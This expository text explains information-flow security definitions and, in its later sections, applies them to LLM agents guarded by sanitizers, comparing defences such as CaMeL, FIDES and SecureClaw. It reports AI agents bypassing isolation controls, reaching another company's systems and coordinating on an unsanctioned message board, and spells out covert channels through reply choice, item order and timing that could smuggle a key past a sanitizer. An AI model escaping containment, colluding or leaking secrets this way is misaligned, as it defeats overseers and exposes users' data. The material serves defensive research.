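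They depend on the hardware more than the rest of the proof does. The kernel can clear or divide a component only if the processor provides a way to control it, and processors contain other shared components besides the cache, such as the tables that predict which instruction comes next. If there are several cores, U and X can run at the same moment, so clearing a shared cache between turns no longer helps.

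## A program with one release statement: limiting where without limiting what

A kernel such as seL4 can enforce the arrows between components, but what a trusted component releases depends on its own code. In a program of several thousand lines, the designer may want only one line to release anything. *Controlled Declassification based on Intransitive Noninterference* (Mantel and Sands, 2004) applies the idea of a downgrader to individual statements. The programmer marks the statements that may release secrets, and every other statement must obey the ordinary multilevel policy.

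Take a program that checks a bank customer's PIN. It has three secret variables: `pin` is the correct PIN, `guess` is the number the customer has typed, and `key` is an encryption key that the check does not need. The variable `out` is public. Square brackets mark the one statement that may release something:

`[out := (pin = guess)]`

This sets `out` to "yes" if the two numbers match and to "no" otherwise. The brackets matter only when someone checks whether the program is secure, and don't affect how it runs.

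### Ordinary flows and exceptions

Mantel and Sands's policies have two relations between levels. The relation ≤ orders the levels in the usual way, and ordinary statements may move information only upward in this order. The second relation, ⇝, lists the exceptions that marked statements may use, such as secret ⇝ public. It need not be transitive. If the exceptions are top secret ⇝ secret and secret ⇝ public, a single marked statement still may not copy a top-secret value directly to the public level.

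The security condition compares two copies of the program from the point of view of one observer, who may see all variables up to a certain level.

1. The copies start with memories that agree on every variable the observer may see. All other variables may differ.
2. Each copy takes one step. After an ordinary step, the memories must still agree on what the observer may see.
3. After a marked step that releases information from level l to level m, the memories may disagree. But the policy must contain l ⇝ m, the observer must be able to see level m, and the memories must already have differed in something visible at level l.
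4. The comparison starts afresh with the rest of the program, from any two memories that agree on what the observer may see.

A program is secure if it passes for every observer.

Because of the fresh start, a marked statement permits a release only in its own step. The program `[out := pin]; copy := pin`, where `copy` is public, fails. The public already knows the PIN by the second statement, but the comparison restarts with memories in which `pin` may differ again, and the unmarked statement makes that difference visible. The program `[out := pin]; copy := out` passes. This condition is much stricter than IP-security, in which any action by the downgrader permits the release of everything the secret domain has done so far. *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* similarly refines the machine model by letting a policy count only some of a downgrader's actions as releases, so that changing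 a password need not release anything.

The two copies must also run in step. A program that takes one step when the PIN matches and two when it doesn't fails, even if neither branch uses a public variable. Sabelfeld and Sands note that this strictness protects against an attacker who controls a program's thread scheduling, but can also exclude programs most people would consider secure.

Nobody can compare all pairs of memories one by one, so Mantel and Sands added a type system, a set of rules that a tool can apply to the program text. They proved that every program that follows the rules satisfies the condition. Mantel and Reinhard (2007), in *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security*, use rules of the same kind for a closely related condition:

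- In an ordinary assignment, the variables on the right must have levels at or below the level of the variable on the left.
- In a marked assignment, an exception may take the place of ≤.
- The condition of a loop must be public.
- If a program branches on a secret, the two branches must look the same to anyone who may not see that secret.
- A sequence of statements passes if each statement does.

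The rule for branches catches leaks through the choice between marked statements. Suppose `a` and `b` are secret, and a program runs `[out := a]` if the PIN matches and `[out := b]` otherwise. Both assignments are marked, but the choice between them depends on the PIN, and no marked statement releases that information. Mantel and Sands's condition therefore rejects the program. The programmer has to release the result of the comparison in a marked statement first, then branch on the public copy. A rival definition by Mads Dam accepts the shorter version, and Sabelfeld and Sands consider this definition to give weaker control over where information is released.

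### Laundering a key through the PIN

Now suppose a careless or hostile programmer writes

`pin := key; [out := pin]`

The program overwrites the PIN with the encryption key and then publishes it. The table shows two copies of the program that differ only in the key, which is unrealistically short here.

| | Copy 1: pin, guess, key, out | Copy 2: pin, guess, key, out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1111, 2222, 2222, 0 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 0 |
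| After `pin := key` | 2222, 2222, 2222, 0 | 3333, 2222, 3333, 0 |
| After `[out := pin]` | 2222, 2222, 2222, 2222 | 3333, 2222, 3333, 3333 |

Mantel and Sands's condition accepts this program. The ordinary step leaves `out` the same in both copies. The marked step makes `out` differ, which is allowed because the policy contains secret ⇝ public and the copies already differed in a secret variable. The type rules also accept the program, since `pin := key` only moves a secret into another secret variable. The comparison has restarted by the time of the release, so it doesn't depend on where the value of `pin` came from.

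A reviewer who reads only the marked line would at least see that it publishes the whole of `pin` instead of the result of a check. But the programmer can leave that line exactly as the bank approved it:

`pin := (next bit of key); guess := 1; [out := (pin = guess)]`

Each pass through these statements publishes one bit of the key, so a loop with a public counter can publish the whole key without breaking any of the rules.

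A what-rule for the PIN check would let the public learn only whether `pin` and `guess` matched when the program started. Formally, if two starting memories agree on the public variables and on the answer to "pin = guess", the public must see the same results from both. The program violates this rule because the copies in the table both start with the answer "no" but end with different values of `out`. It would violate even a what-rule that let the public learn the entire PIN, because both copies start with the PIN 1111.

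A what-rule on its own has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't limit where information is released. Delimited release, a definition by Sabelfeld and Andrew Myers, collects the permitted expressions from marked statements anywhere in the program. Sabelfeld and Sands show that it accepts programs in which the marked statement can never run and an unmarked one releases the same expression instead. The public learns only what is permitted, but the bank's reviewers would be inspecting a statement that never runs. Mantel and Sands's condition rejects such a program.

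### Four principles for a definition of release

Sabelfeld and Sands proposed four principles as sanity checks for definitions of this kind. Applying them to the PIN program shows which mistakes a good where-rule avoids.

Semantic consistency means that replacing code that releases nothing with equivalent code doesn't change whether the program is secure. Under Mantel and Sands's condition, for example, rewriting `pin := key` as `pin := key + 0` makes no difference. But two pieces of code count as equivalent only if they take the same number of steps, so a secure program can become insecure if one branch of a test on a secret gains a step that does nothing.

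Conservativity requires a program without releases to satisfy plain noninterference. If the programmer removes the brackets from the PIN check, `out` still depends on `pin`, so the program must fail, and it does.

Adding a mark to a secure program should never make it insecure. This is monotonicity of release, and Mantel and Sands's condition violates it. Consider

`if pin = 42 then [out := out] else out := out`

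Nothing changes in either branch, and the program is secure without the brackets. With the brackets, it fails the condition, because a marked step in one copy must match a marked step in the other. This amounts to assuming that an attacker can see a release taking place even if it reveals nothing. Sabelfeld and Sands suggested treating a release that reveals nothing as an ordinary step. Mantel and Reinhard's WHERE condition, which governs the place of release, drops the requirement that the two steps carry the same mark. They proved that WHERE satisfies monotonicity. It also lets one marked statement combine information from several levels.

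Non-occlusion is the principle that a release must not hide other leaks. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a naive definition that violates it: a program is secure if, for any two runs, either both look the same to the public or at least one includes a release. This definition satisfies the other three principles, but it accepts `[out := 0]; copy := key`, which publishes the key, because the program includes a release, even though it releases only the constant 0. Mantel and Sands's condition rejects the program because it starts afresh after every step.

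But the laundering program passes too, and it is unclear whether this violates non-occlusion. Sabelfeld and Sands count it as occlusion when a release intended only for encrypted data is applied to plaintext, and publishing the key through the PIN check looks like the same thing. Yet they conclude that Mantel and Sands's condition satisfies the principle. These judgements are compatible only if "leak" means a flow that the policy forbids, and a policy containing only secret ⇝ public does not forbid releasing the key. Mantel and Reinhard point out that nobody can prove non-occlusion for a new definition of security, because the proof would need another definition of what counts as a leak. A where-rule can therefore pass every check the principles offer and still allow the program to release the key.

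### Escape hatches

Askarov, Barthe and colleagues (2008) argue in *Report on safe information release* that a system has to control all the dimensions of release, because it is only as secure as its weakest point. Mantel and Reinhard combined two of them, where and what. Their policies contain the exceptions that govern where release may happen and a list of escape hatches. An escape hatch names an expression and a level, and observers at that level or above may learn the expression's initial value. For the PIN check, the only escape hatch names the expression "pin = guess" and the public level.

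Their condition WHAT1 again compares two copies step by step. The starting memories must agree on the public variables and on the value of every hatch, and they must still agree on both after each step. In the table, `pin` and `guess` start out different in both copies. After `pin := key`, they are equal in copy 1 but not in copy 2. WHAT1 therefore rejects the program at its first statement, before anything has become public. The version that releases the key bit by bit fails in the same way.

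WHAT1 is so strict that it also rejects `pin := key` when that is the whole program and nothing is released. A second condition, WHAT2, avoids this by letting the prover ignore hatches that the program doesn't use. But under WHAT2, `pin := key` and `[out := (pin = guess)]` are each secure on their own, while the first followed by the second is not.

Mantel and Reinhard found that no what-rule can avoid both problems. The PIN check by itself must be secure, since the hatch exists to permit it, and the laundering program must be insecure. If `pin := key` counts as secure, two secure programs combine into an insecure one, so nobody can check a large program part by part. If it counts as insecure, adding a hatch has made a harmless program insecure, which violates monotonicity. A bank that checks its software in separate modules will probably prefer WHAT1 and accept some false alarms.

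The combined type system adds two requirements to the rules about levels. A statement may assign only a value that observers of the target variable may know, given the hatches. And no statement may assign to a variable that occurs in a hatch, unless the hatch consists of that variable alone. Mantel and Reinhard proved that a program that follows all the rules satisfies WHERE, WHAT1 and WHAT2. The ban on assignments also excludes some programs that satisfy WHAT1. For example, a program that lets a customer choose a new PIN and then checks it can satisfy WHAT1, given a further hatch for "newpin = guess", but the type system rejects it.

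Even the combined conditions do not prevent an unwanted release that the hatches permit. Mantel and Reinhard give the example of a mail filter that checks each email for malware, publishes the result for statistics, and forwards the email to a reader if it is clean. The public hatches cover only the result of the check, so no email can become public. But the hatch for the reader covers the email whether or not it is clean, so a filter that forwarded everything unchecked would satisfy the same policy. Mantel and Reinhard acknowledge that their policy does not require the mail to be clean, and say that a different one could.

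### Filter functions on arrows

An escape hatch refers to the values at the start of a run, so it can't depend on how many times the program has already answered. An attacker who can repeat the PIN check with different guesses can find any four-digit PIN within 10,000 runs, even though each run releases only what the hatch allows.

The functions that Chong and van der Meyden attach to arrows can express a limit over a whole history. If the arrow from D to L carries a function f, then L gets only the value of f instead of D's whole tree, and that value can depend on everything that has happened so far. Writing tf for the new version of ta, the rule for an action a by D after the run α is

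tf(αa, L) = (tf(α, L), f(α, a)).

Arrows without a function work as before, and so does the definition of security, with tf in place of ta.

For the PIN check, let H set the PIN and store the key, L type guesses, and D answer them. The arrows are H → D, L → D and D → L, and only D → L carries a function. The function returns "yes" if L's latest guess equals the latest PIN and "no" otherwise. After three answers, it always returns "locked".

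This filter implies that a secure system as a whole never reveals anything about the key to L. Suppose two runs differ only in the keys that H stores. L's value of tf consists of L's own actions and the results of f, neither of which depends on the keys, so it is the same in both runs. In a secure system, L's observations must then be the same too. A checker that launders the key through the PIN would show L something different in the two runs, so it isn't secure under this definition.

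A similar argument limits what L learns about the PIN. If L has tried three different numbers and got "no" each time, its value of tf and its observations would have been the same with any of the other 9,997 PINs. The filter also works if the customer changes the PIN, because f refers to the latest one. A fixed list of initial values can't handle such a change as directly. However, f only specifies what D may reveal. Someone still has to prove that D's code reveals no more, and that may be easier with a type system that has escape hatches.

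### Release that nobody can use

Escape hatches work badly for encryption. Suppose a policy has a hatch for the encrypted form of `key`, because anybody may see the ciphertext. With a fixed method of encryption, different plaintexts give different ciphertexts, so two memories that agree on the ciphertext also agree on the plaintext. Sabelfeld and Sands show that delimited release therefore lets a program publish the ciphertext and then the plaintext. The definition is based on what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out, and such an observer could break the encryption anyway.

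*Intransitive Non-Interference for Cryptographic Purposes* (Backes and Pfitzmann, 2003) adapted intransitive noninterference to this problem by combining it with probability and limits on computation. The secret influences the ciphertext, but no observer with feasible computing power can use that influence.

Cryptographers commonly state such limits as a guessing game. The secret user picks one of two messages at random, and the observer, who sees everything that reaches the public side, guesses which one. Blind guessing succeeds half the time. The system is secure if no observer whose computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the key can do noticeably better. For example, an observer who tries 2^40 (about a trillion) different 128-bit keys has a 1 in 2^88 chance of finding the right one. Plain noninterference would require that no observer, however powerful, do any better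 than blind guessing.

Askarov and colleagues extend noninterference in a corresponding way to programs that generate keys, encrypt and decrypt. Their condition treats ciphertexts as giving an attacker no useful information, and a type system enforces it. Peeter Laud then proved that the guarantee holds against attackers with limited computing power if the encryption method has some natural properties.

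Laundering matters much less if the only marked statement encrypts whatever it releases. A program that copies `key` into the message beforehand still publishes only a ciphertext. If the program is limited in where it releases information, there is then little need to limit what it releases, provided that the encryption is sound and the length of the message doesn't leak information.

### When the indirect flow is forbidden too

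Under all the definitions so far, a missing arrow from A to C bans only direct flow. Sometimes a designer also wants to ban indirect flow. For example, a user of a social network may let friends see a photo but not friends of friends, even if a friend is willing to pass it on. Lu and Zhang introduced a definition for such policies in 2020 and called them nontransitive. Ahmadpanah, Askarov and Sabelfeld warn in *Nontransitive Policies Transpiled* against confusing them with intransitive policies.

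In a nontransitive policy, a component's final values may depend only on the initial values of components that have a direct arrow to it. With the policy secret → checker → public, even the PIN check that releases only "yes" or "no" violates the policy, because both answers depend on the PIN.

This is close to what P-security requires when the policy isn't transitive. That combination splits the middle component into two isolated halves. Rushby therefore saw no use for it, but when components don't trust each other, such isolation is the purpose of the policy. *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* gives another reason to take the combination seriously. In its example, u's action flips a bit that v sees, and v's action flips a bit that w sees. The machine is P-secure because w's bit depends only on how often v acts. But if v is a person, v can look at the first bit before deciding whether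 to act. Information from u can then reach w through v's decision, and only after v has seen it. When the middle component is a program inside the system, there is no outside decision to carry the information, so the flow stops.

Lu and Zhang's example has components Alice, Bob and Charlie, with the arrows Alice → Bob and Bob → Charlie. Bob has a value of his own and one he receives from Alice. He may send Charlie his own value but not Alice's.

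Ahmadpanah and colleagues showed that such policies reduce to ordinary transitive ones. Each component gets two labels, one for the information it starts with and one for the information it may end up with. A label is a set of components, and information may flow from one label to another if the second set contains the first.

| Component | Starts with | May end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | {A} | {A} |
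| Bob | {B} | {A, B} |
| Charlie | {C} | {B, C} |

The labels still express the original policy, even though set inclusion is transitive. Alice's value may reach Bob because {A, B} contains {A}, and Bob's own value may reach Charlie because {B, C} contains {B}. Alice's value keeps the label {A} when Bob receives it, and {B, C} doesn't contain {A}, so her value is not allowed to reach Charlie by any route.

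The program needs a small change to fit the labels. It must copy every variable into a temporary one at the start, do all its work on the temporary variables, and copy the results into a separate set of final variables at the end. Ahmadpanah and colleagues proved that the original program satisfies the nontransitive policy exactly when the changed program satisfies the transitive one. Existing tools for multilevel policies can therefore check nontransitive policies too.

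One test of JOANA, an analyser for Java programs, used a client program that could read a bank's data and write to a log. The bank's data was not supposed to influence the log. The client wrote a customer's number to the log only if the balance was positive. It never copied the balance, but anyone who read the log could tell which customers had money. JOANA reported this flow and accepted a version of the client that only counted accesses.

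The number of possible labels doubles with every component, so 20 components give 1,048,576 labels. Ahmadpanah and colleagues also give a smaller set of labels that grows at most quadratically with the number of components. These labels record less about where a value came from, so they are less suitable for policies that change or allow declassification.

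## An LLM agent whose only exit is a sanitizer

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model receives a task in ordinary language, chooses which software tools to call, and reads what they return. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user.

The model takes in instructions and data as a single stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Many designers therefore let it read secrets but put a sanitizer, a program or second model that checks or rewrites its output, between it and the outside world. A mail assistant of this kind has five domains:

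- Mail, the store of the user's messages
- Web, pages that anybody may have written
- Model, the language model
- Sanitizer
- Tool, which sends emails and web requests, and whose effects outsiders can see

The policy has the arrows Mail → Model, Web → Model, Model → Sanitizer and Sanitizer → Tool, but no arrow Model → Tool. It also has no arrow Model → Web, because the address of a requested page can carry data to whoever runs the site. A page request is therefore an outbound message and has to go through Sanitizer and Tool.

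The missing arrow keeps the contents of Mail from leaving unchecked, and instructions planted in Web from acting on the outside world unchecked.

### What the definitions would require

P-security would stop the assistant from sending anything that depends on the user's mail, because Mail has no arrow to Tool. The weaker definitions allow such messages under different conditions.

Let m be the arrival of an email, p a proposal by Model and s a release by Sanitizer. For Tool, the intransitive purge of "m p s m p" is "m p s", so IP-security requires that an email arriving after the last release have no effect on Tool. But a single release allows Tool to depend on everything that came before it. If Sanitizer approves the reply "Tuesday suits me" and a faulty mail program attaches the whole mailbox, the assistant is still IP-secure.

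TA-security adds little here, because Model receives from both Mail and Web and may pass on the order of their events. The exception is the pair of runs "m s p s" and "s m p s", which differ in whether the email arrived before or after the first release. IP-security lets Tool reveal this difference, but TA-security does not, because no domain has arrows from both Mail and Sanitizer. Adding a clock to the policy, or an arrow from Sanitizer back to Model for reporting refusals, would allow Tool to reveal the order.

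Of the three, only TO-security concerns inspection. It requires that whatever Tool sends follow from what Sanitizer had observed before the release, so a sanitizer that reads the text of a reply but not its attachment does not satisfy it.

An agent that sends everything through its sanitizer can still leak secrets if the running system has another exit, if its choice among approved messages reveals a secret, or if the sanitizer forwards material it has not examined.

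### Exits that the design leaves out

The seL4 proof showed that one kernel on one processor enforces the missing arrows in its policy. An agent's tools often run on several machines and use services that other people maintain, and any of these machines or services may offer a path from Model to the outside.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models, during internal tests in July 2026, bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to look only at events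 between 7 and 13 July.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, attributes the failure partly to incomplete mediation, meaning that some requests reached the outside without passing a check. A shared service connected the agents to the internet and to each other. In the policy's terms, this service was an extra domain in the running system, with an arrow from Model and an arrow to the outside, and nobody had made it a sanitizer.

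Smaller products have had the same fault. The paper describes a version of the ChatGPT app that displayed images whose addresses could carry a user's data to an outside server. It also describes Claude Code, a programming agent that required human approval for many commands that could send data out, though one was overlooked. Neither flow would pass through a sanitizer that checks outgoing emails.

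One remedy is to remove the model's ability to act directly. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) lets only one trusted component, the executor, call services that change anything outside the system. The model can propose an email but cannot send it. The system's construction therefore enforces the missing arrow from the model to the outside, provided that every such service can be reached only through the executor, which the paper lists as an assumption.

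Blocking outside actions doesn't stop secrets from spreading inside the system. Ma and Schmid tested this with AgentLeak, a benchmark that also counts secrets that agents pass to each other or leave in shared memory. An unprotected system leaked in 93.95% of 496 cases. Faramesh, a defence that had stopped every attack on another benchmark, also leaked in 93.95%. SecureClaw, which also keeps raw secrets away from the model, leaked in 3.23%. These internal leaks may do no harm with a single assistant, but they matter if another agent that reads the shared memory has its own exit.

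### Sixteen replies and eight items

Now suppose there is no other exit, and the sanitizer requires every message to be one of 16 fixed replies, such as "Thank you, I will read this" or "I am away until Monday". None contains anything secret, but a planted instruction can tell the model to choose each reply according to the next four bits of a secret, as hostile code in Red could do with the 16 headers that Bypass accepted. Sixty-four replies are then enough to send a 256-bit encryption key.

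The order of harmless items can carry more. If the assistant sends a list of eight items, each of which the sanitizer has found clean, and the model chooses their order, there are 8! = 40,320 possible lists. Each list carries up to

log₂(8!) ≈ 15.3 bits,

so 17 lists carry the whole key.

The sanitizer can close this channel by sorting every list alphabetically. If the model also decides which of the eight items to include, sorting still leaves 2⁸ = 256 possible lists, or 8 bits. Timing is another channel: a model that can choose the minute within an hour when a reply goes out has 60 options, or about 5.9 bits, compared with 4 bits for choosing among 16 replies.

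Limiting the number of messages slows the leak but doesn't stop it. At ten fixed replies a day, the model can send 40 bits a day and finish leaking the key on the seventh day. A filter function on the arrow from Sanitizer to Tool could define such a limit exactly.

Most useful assistants write free text instead of choosing from fixed replies. An email with 50 places where either of two synonyms would fit can carry 50 bits and still read normally. These figures are upper limits, and a model that makes mistakes in following the coding scheme will send less. A sanitizer that looks for forbidden words or numbers does not limit any of these channels.

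People can also extract secrets through an agent's choices, without any coding scheme. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, gave an agent a page that mixed a person's real private records with invented ones and asked it to clean up the page. The agent deleted the invented records but refused to touch the real ones, which revealed which were real even though it had written nothing sensitive. Each record it kept or deleted gave the attacker up to one bit, which was enough to tell whether that record was real.

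Their other two attacks also avoid anything that looks like a request for information. In one, the attacker shares a document with a blank section and asks the agent to add its notes. In the other, the request arrives through one channel and the disclosure leaves through another, so the agent doesn't connect them. The agent's instructions required consent before it answered any request for private information, and a search procedure had already hardened those instructions against earlier attacks. The three new attacks still extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the earlier ones.

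Shim and colleagues conclude that the model should not decide whether a check applies. Their system, FlowSeal, uses a program outside the model to intercept every call that writes or shares something. Labels based on where a record came from determine whether it is protected. When the check requires judging whether a proposed text gives away a protected record, FlowSeal uses a separate language model that sees only the records and the text, not the attacker's conversation. That judgement can still be wrong, but the attacker can no longer prevent it from being made.

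### Forwarding text that nobody has read

Many agents now handle secrets by reference, so their checks don't inspect the content. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records who may read it, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. The planner is the part of the agent that chooses the next step. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the planner's conversation, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

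Suppose the user asks the agent to send the top three emails to a colleague over Slack. The planner calls the mail tool and gets back a name, such as "emails_0", instead of the emails' text. It then calls the Slack tool with that name as the message, and FIDES fills in the text. Before the message goes out, a policy check compares the people in the Slack conversation with the people allowed to read the emails, without using the text itself.

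By the standard of TO-security, the planner is again forwarding an attachment it hasn't opened. But here that protects the planner, because text it never reads can't redirect it. Since the planner doesn't inspect the text, the decision to release it is only as reliable as the text's label. If a summary draws on one email that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read, FIDES lets only B and C read the summary. But if A pastes D's medical record into an email to B, a label based on sender and recipient doesn't record that the text concerns D.

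SecureClaw also passes references, and it ties each approval to one exact request. When the model proposes to send an invoice, a trusted component writes out the recipient, the channel, the user's session, and the invoice's reference and version in a fixed form, then computes a cryptographic code from them. The approval is valid only for that code. The executor recomputes the code before sending and refuses if anything has changed or the approval has already been used. This rules out the faulty mail program that attaches the whole mailbox to an approved reply, even though that program satisfies IP-security.

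Whether SecureClaw could satisfy TO-security depends on how we group its components into domains. The component that stores the invoice has seen its full text, so if all the trusted components form one domain, that domain's view includes the text before the release. If the component that approves requests is a separate domain, it has seen only a reference, just as the publisher in the redaction example had seen only black boxes.

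Even a sanitizer that reads everything can be targeted by planted instructions if it is a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attacks prepared separately against a model and its guard got past both together. TO-security doesn't help here, because the sanitizer has seen the planted sentence that fools it.

### What CaMeL, FIDES and LLMbda guarantee

CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text and returns values, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call. This tracking hasn't been proved complete, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information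 Flow* that it misses two kinds of flow.

One is a flow through a branch that the program doesn't take. The following program, adapted from a classic example from the 1970s, reveals to an outsider whether a bank balance is above a threshold. Both `rich` and `tmp` start as public variables with the value "yes".

| Step | Balance above threshold | Balance below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above the threshold, set `tmp` to "no" | `tmp` = no, now secret | skipped: `tmp` = yes, still public |
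| If `tmp` is "yes", set `rich` to "no" | skipped: `rich` = yes, still public | `rich` = no, still public |
| If `rich` is "yes", send an email | sent | not sent |

CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program actually changes it in a branch that depends on a secret. In both columns `rich` remains public, so the policy allows the email, and whether it is sent depends on the balance.

The other flow goes through CaMeL's retry loop. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the first model for a new one. The loop runs outside the interpreter, so nothing tracks the information a failure reveals. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on one bit of a secret, and a program that can provoke 256 such attempts can extract a 256-bit key. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce this leak, but without a formal guarantee.

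FIDES has a theorem for a property called explicit secrecy. For any fixed sequence of steps that the agent might perform, two starting states that differ only in secret data must lead to the same public data. This rules out copying a secret into a public message. It doesn't cover information in the choice of sequence, so an outsider who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about the secret. In the example of the eight clean items, a planner that has read the key can encode 15.3 bits of it in the order it sends them. Explicit secrecy permits this because each message contains only public data.

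Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property, explicit secrecy, because full noninterference would forbid nearly every call with public effects once the agent had read anything secret. They consider explicit secrecy enough to stop most practical injections. Garby and colleagues reply that it is weakest where agents are most flexible, because an agent that writes and runs its own programs can easily turn data into choices and repeat a small leak many times. FIDES allows a policy to let through values of small types, such as yes-or-no answers, on the ground that they carry little information. Garby and colleagues also object to this rule, because someone auditing a run can't tell whether such a value was the intended exception or a leak.

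Each side is right about a different kind of attacker. The order of tool calls is of little use to someone who plants one sentence in an email and hopes for a bank transfer, but a capable model could make good use of it if the model is itself trying to get a secret out or is following detailed instructions that an attacker planted.

Garby and colleagues present LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. If a branch that depends on a secret tries to add a message to a public conversation, the program stops. They prove a theorem that covers every program in the language, including those written by a model. If two starting states differ only in data that an observer may not see, the observer can't tell the results apart, except possibly by whether the program finishes. The computer-checked proof applies to the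 interpreter that actually calls the model. But they assume that all tools and data sources are part of the program, so the theorem doesn't cover real services.

LLMbda also needs exceptions. Its "endorse" instruction declares an untrusted value trusted, and like Mantel and Sands's brackets, it marks the exception in the code. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing a value can't be used to weaken the protection of secrets. But in their agent, Randori, the model that writes the program also chooses where to endorse. It does this before reading any untrusted text, so an attacker can't influence the choice, but the model could still endorse too much.

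Randori also avoids CaMeL's retry problem. It tests and repairs each program in a simulated world with invented data, and runs only the finished program on the real mailbox or bank account. Failures during testing can't reveal any secrets, because the simulated world contains none.

### When the model samples its answers

Language models usually sample each word from a probability distribution, so the same mailbox and request can produce different replies. The definitions for deterministic systems then do not apply.

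nTA-security compares the sets of possible views, which gives very weak protection here. A language model can produce almost any reply with some small probability. If a secret raises the chance of the reply "yes" from 1% to 99%, the set of possible replies stays the same, but a single reply nearly reveals the secret.

Costa and colleagues assume that the model is deterministic. An operator can come close to this by always taking the most probable word, though this makes the model somewhat less flexible. Garby and colleagues compare probabilities instead. Because some programs stop without a result, their condition requires the two distributions of results to be compatible, meaning that some third distribution, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, gives every result at least as much probability as either of them does.

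In the table, the public may see only "yes" or "no", and the secret is one bit. Programs A and B behave the same way when the secret is 0.

| | "yes" | "no" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret is 0 (A and B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Secret is 1 (program A) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Secret is 1 (program B) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Program A passes because the distribution with 0.5 for each answer is at least as high as both of the program's rows and adds up to 1. Program B fails because a distribution at least as high as both of its rows would need 0.6 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", which add up to 1.1.

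Program A still leaks a little, since a missing result means the secret is 1. Garby and colleagues proved a limit on such leaks. The two distributions differ by at most the average probability of getting no result, where the difference is measured as half the sum of the differences between their entries for finished results. For program A, both are 0.1. If programs always finish, the two distributions must be identical.

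The limit applies to one run. If the secret is 1, an assistant that runs program A every day will probably produce no result on at least one day in the first week, because the chance of seven results in a row is 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most of these designs have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in a simulated office suite, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace. The benchmark plants instructions in the data that the agent reads, then measures how often those instructions succeed and how often the agent completes the user's task.

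Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, tested a stricter relative of CaMeL. The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker rejects the plan if any flow in it would break the rules. The model cannot revise the plan. The table compares this design with the others. The figures for completed tasks come from runs without attacks.

| Design and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | For comparison |
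|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 0 | about 50% | about 84%, unprotected agent |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo bank only, GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 runs | 37.5% | 66.7%, policy checks off |
| Randori, AgentDojo bank only, GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 runs | 75% | none with checks off |
| SPA, AgentDojo | 0% | 29.0% | 53.0%, flow control off |
| SecureClaw, AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 0.64% | 60.8% | 70.1%, unprotected agent |
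| FlowSeal, privacy benchmarks | 0–3.3% of private items leaked | 72.4% | 75.9%, best rival defence |

The percentages for FIDES are averages over the four environments. The CaMeL figures come from Garby and colleagues, who reran it. FlowSeal's row measures something different because Shim and colleagues tested attacks in which people manipulate an honest agent through ordinary requests, and did not test prompt injection.

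Flow rules stop nearly all planted instructions, but agents often complete far fewer tasks under them. SPA loses almost half of its tasks when flow control is on, mainly because many ordinary tasks require the agent to act on outside information. Under similar rules, a simple agent completes about 42% of tasks. FIDES loses fewer tasks than the simple agent, and its lead grows from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

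The zeros should be read with some caution. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields in AgentDojo's data that its attacks use. This tests the mechanism cleanly, but someone deploying FIDES wouldn't know which fields future attacks will use. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its policies on, which Costa and colleagues discounted after inspecting them by hand.

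Many of the attacks would fail even without the flow rules. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of bank task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Fixing the program before the agent reads any untrusted text is enough to defeat these, so only the other 47 test the flow rules. Even with its policy checks off, CaMeL let through only 5 attacks in 622 completed runs on two models.

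Randori scored 75% and CaMeL 37.5%, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because both scores come from only 16 tasks, each run three times. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 56% to 94% for Randori and 11% to 64% for CaMeL. Part of the difference comes from Randori's permission to endorse untrusted data, which CaMeL doesn't have. On another model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori's score fell from 75% to 62.5% without that permission.

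None of these tests measures the capacity of a covert channel. They plant instructions to make a transfer, send a message or reveal a password, and record whether the agent complied. A design could score zero on them and still let a model send a key by encoding it in the order of eight items.

### A checker in front of the planner

Several of these designs also put a checker on incoming data, with the arrows Web → Checker → Planner and no arrow from Web to Planner. This is endorsement, and the missing arrow protects the planner's integrity.

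Costa and colleagues give an example. A user asks the agent to look through three emails and, if one of them requests a meeting, to put it in the calendar. The planner has to know whether there is a request, but reading the emails would expose it to planted instructions. FIDES can handle the task in five steps:

1. The mail tool stores the emails in a variable.
2. A separate model without tools reads them and must answer "true" or "false" to the question whether there is a meeting request. The software makes any other output impossible.
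3. The planner reads this one answer.
4. If it is "true", the separate model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without looking inside.

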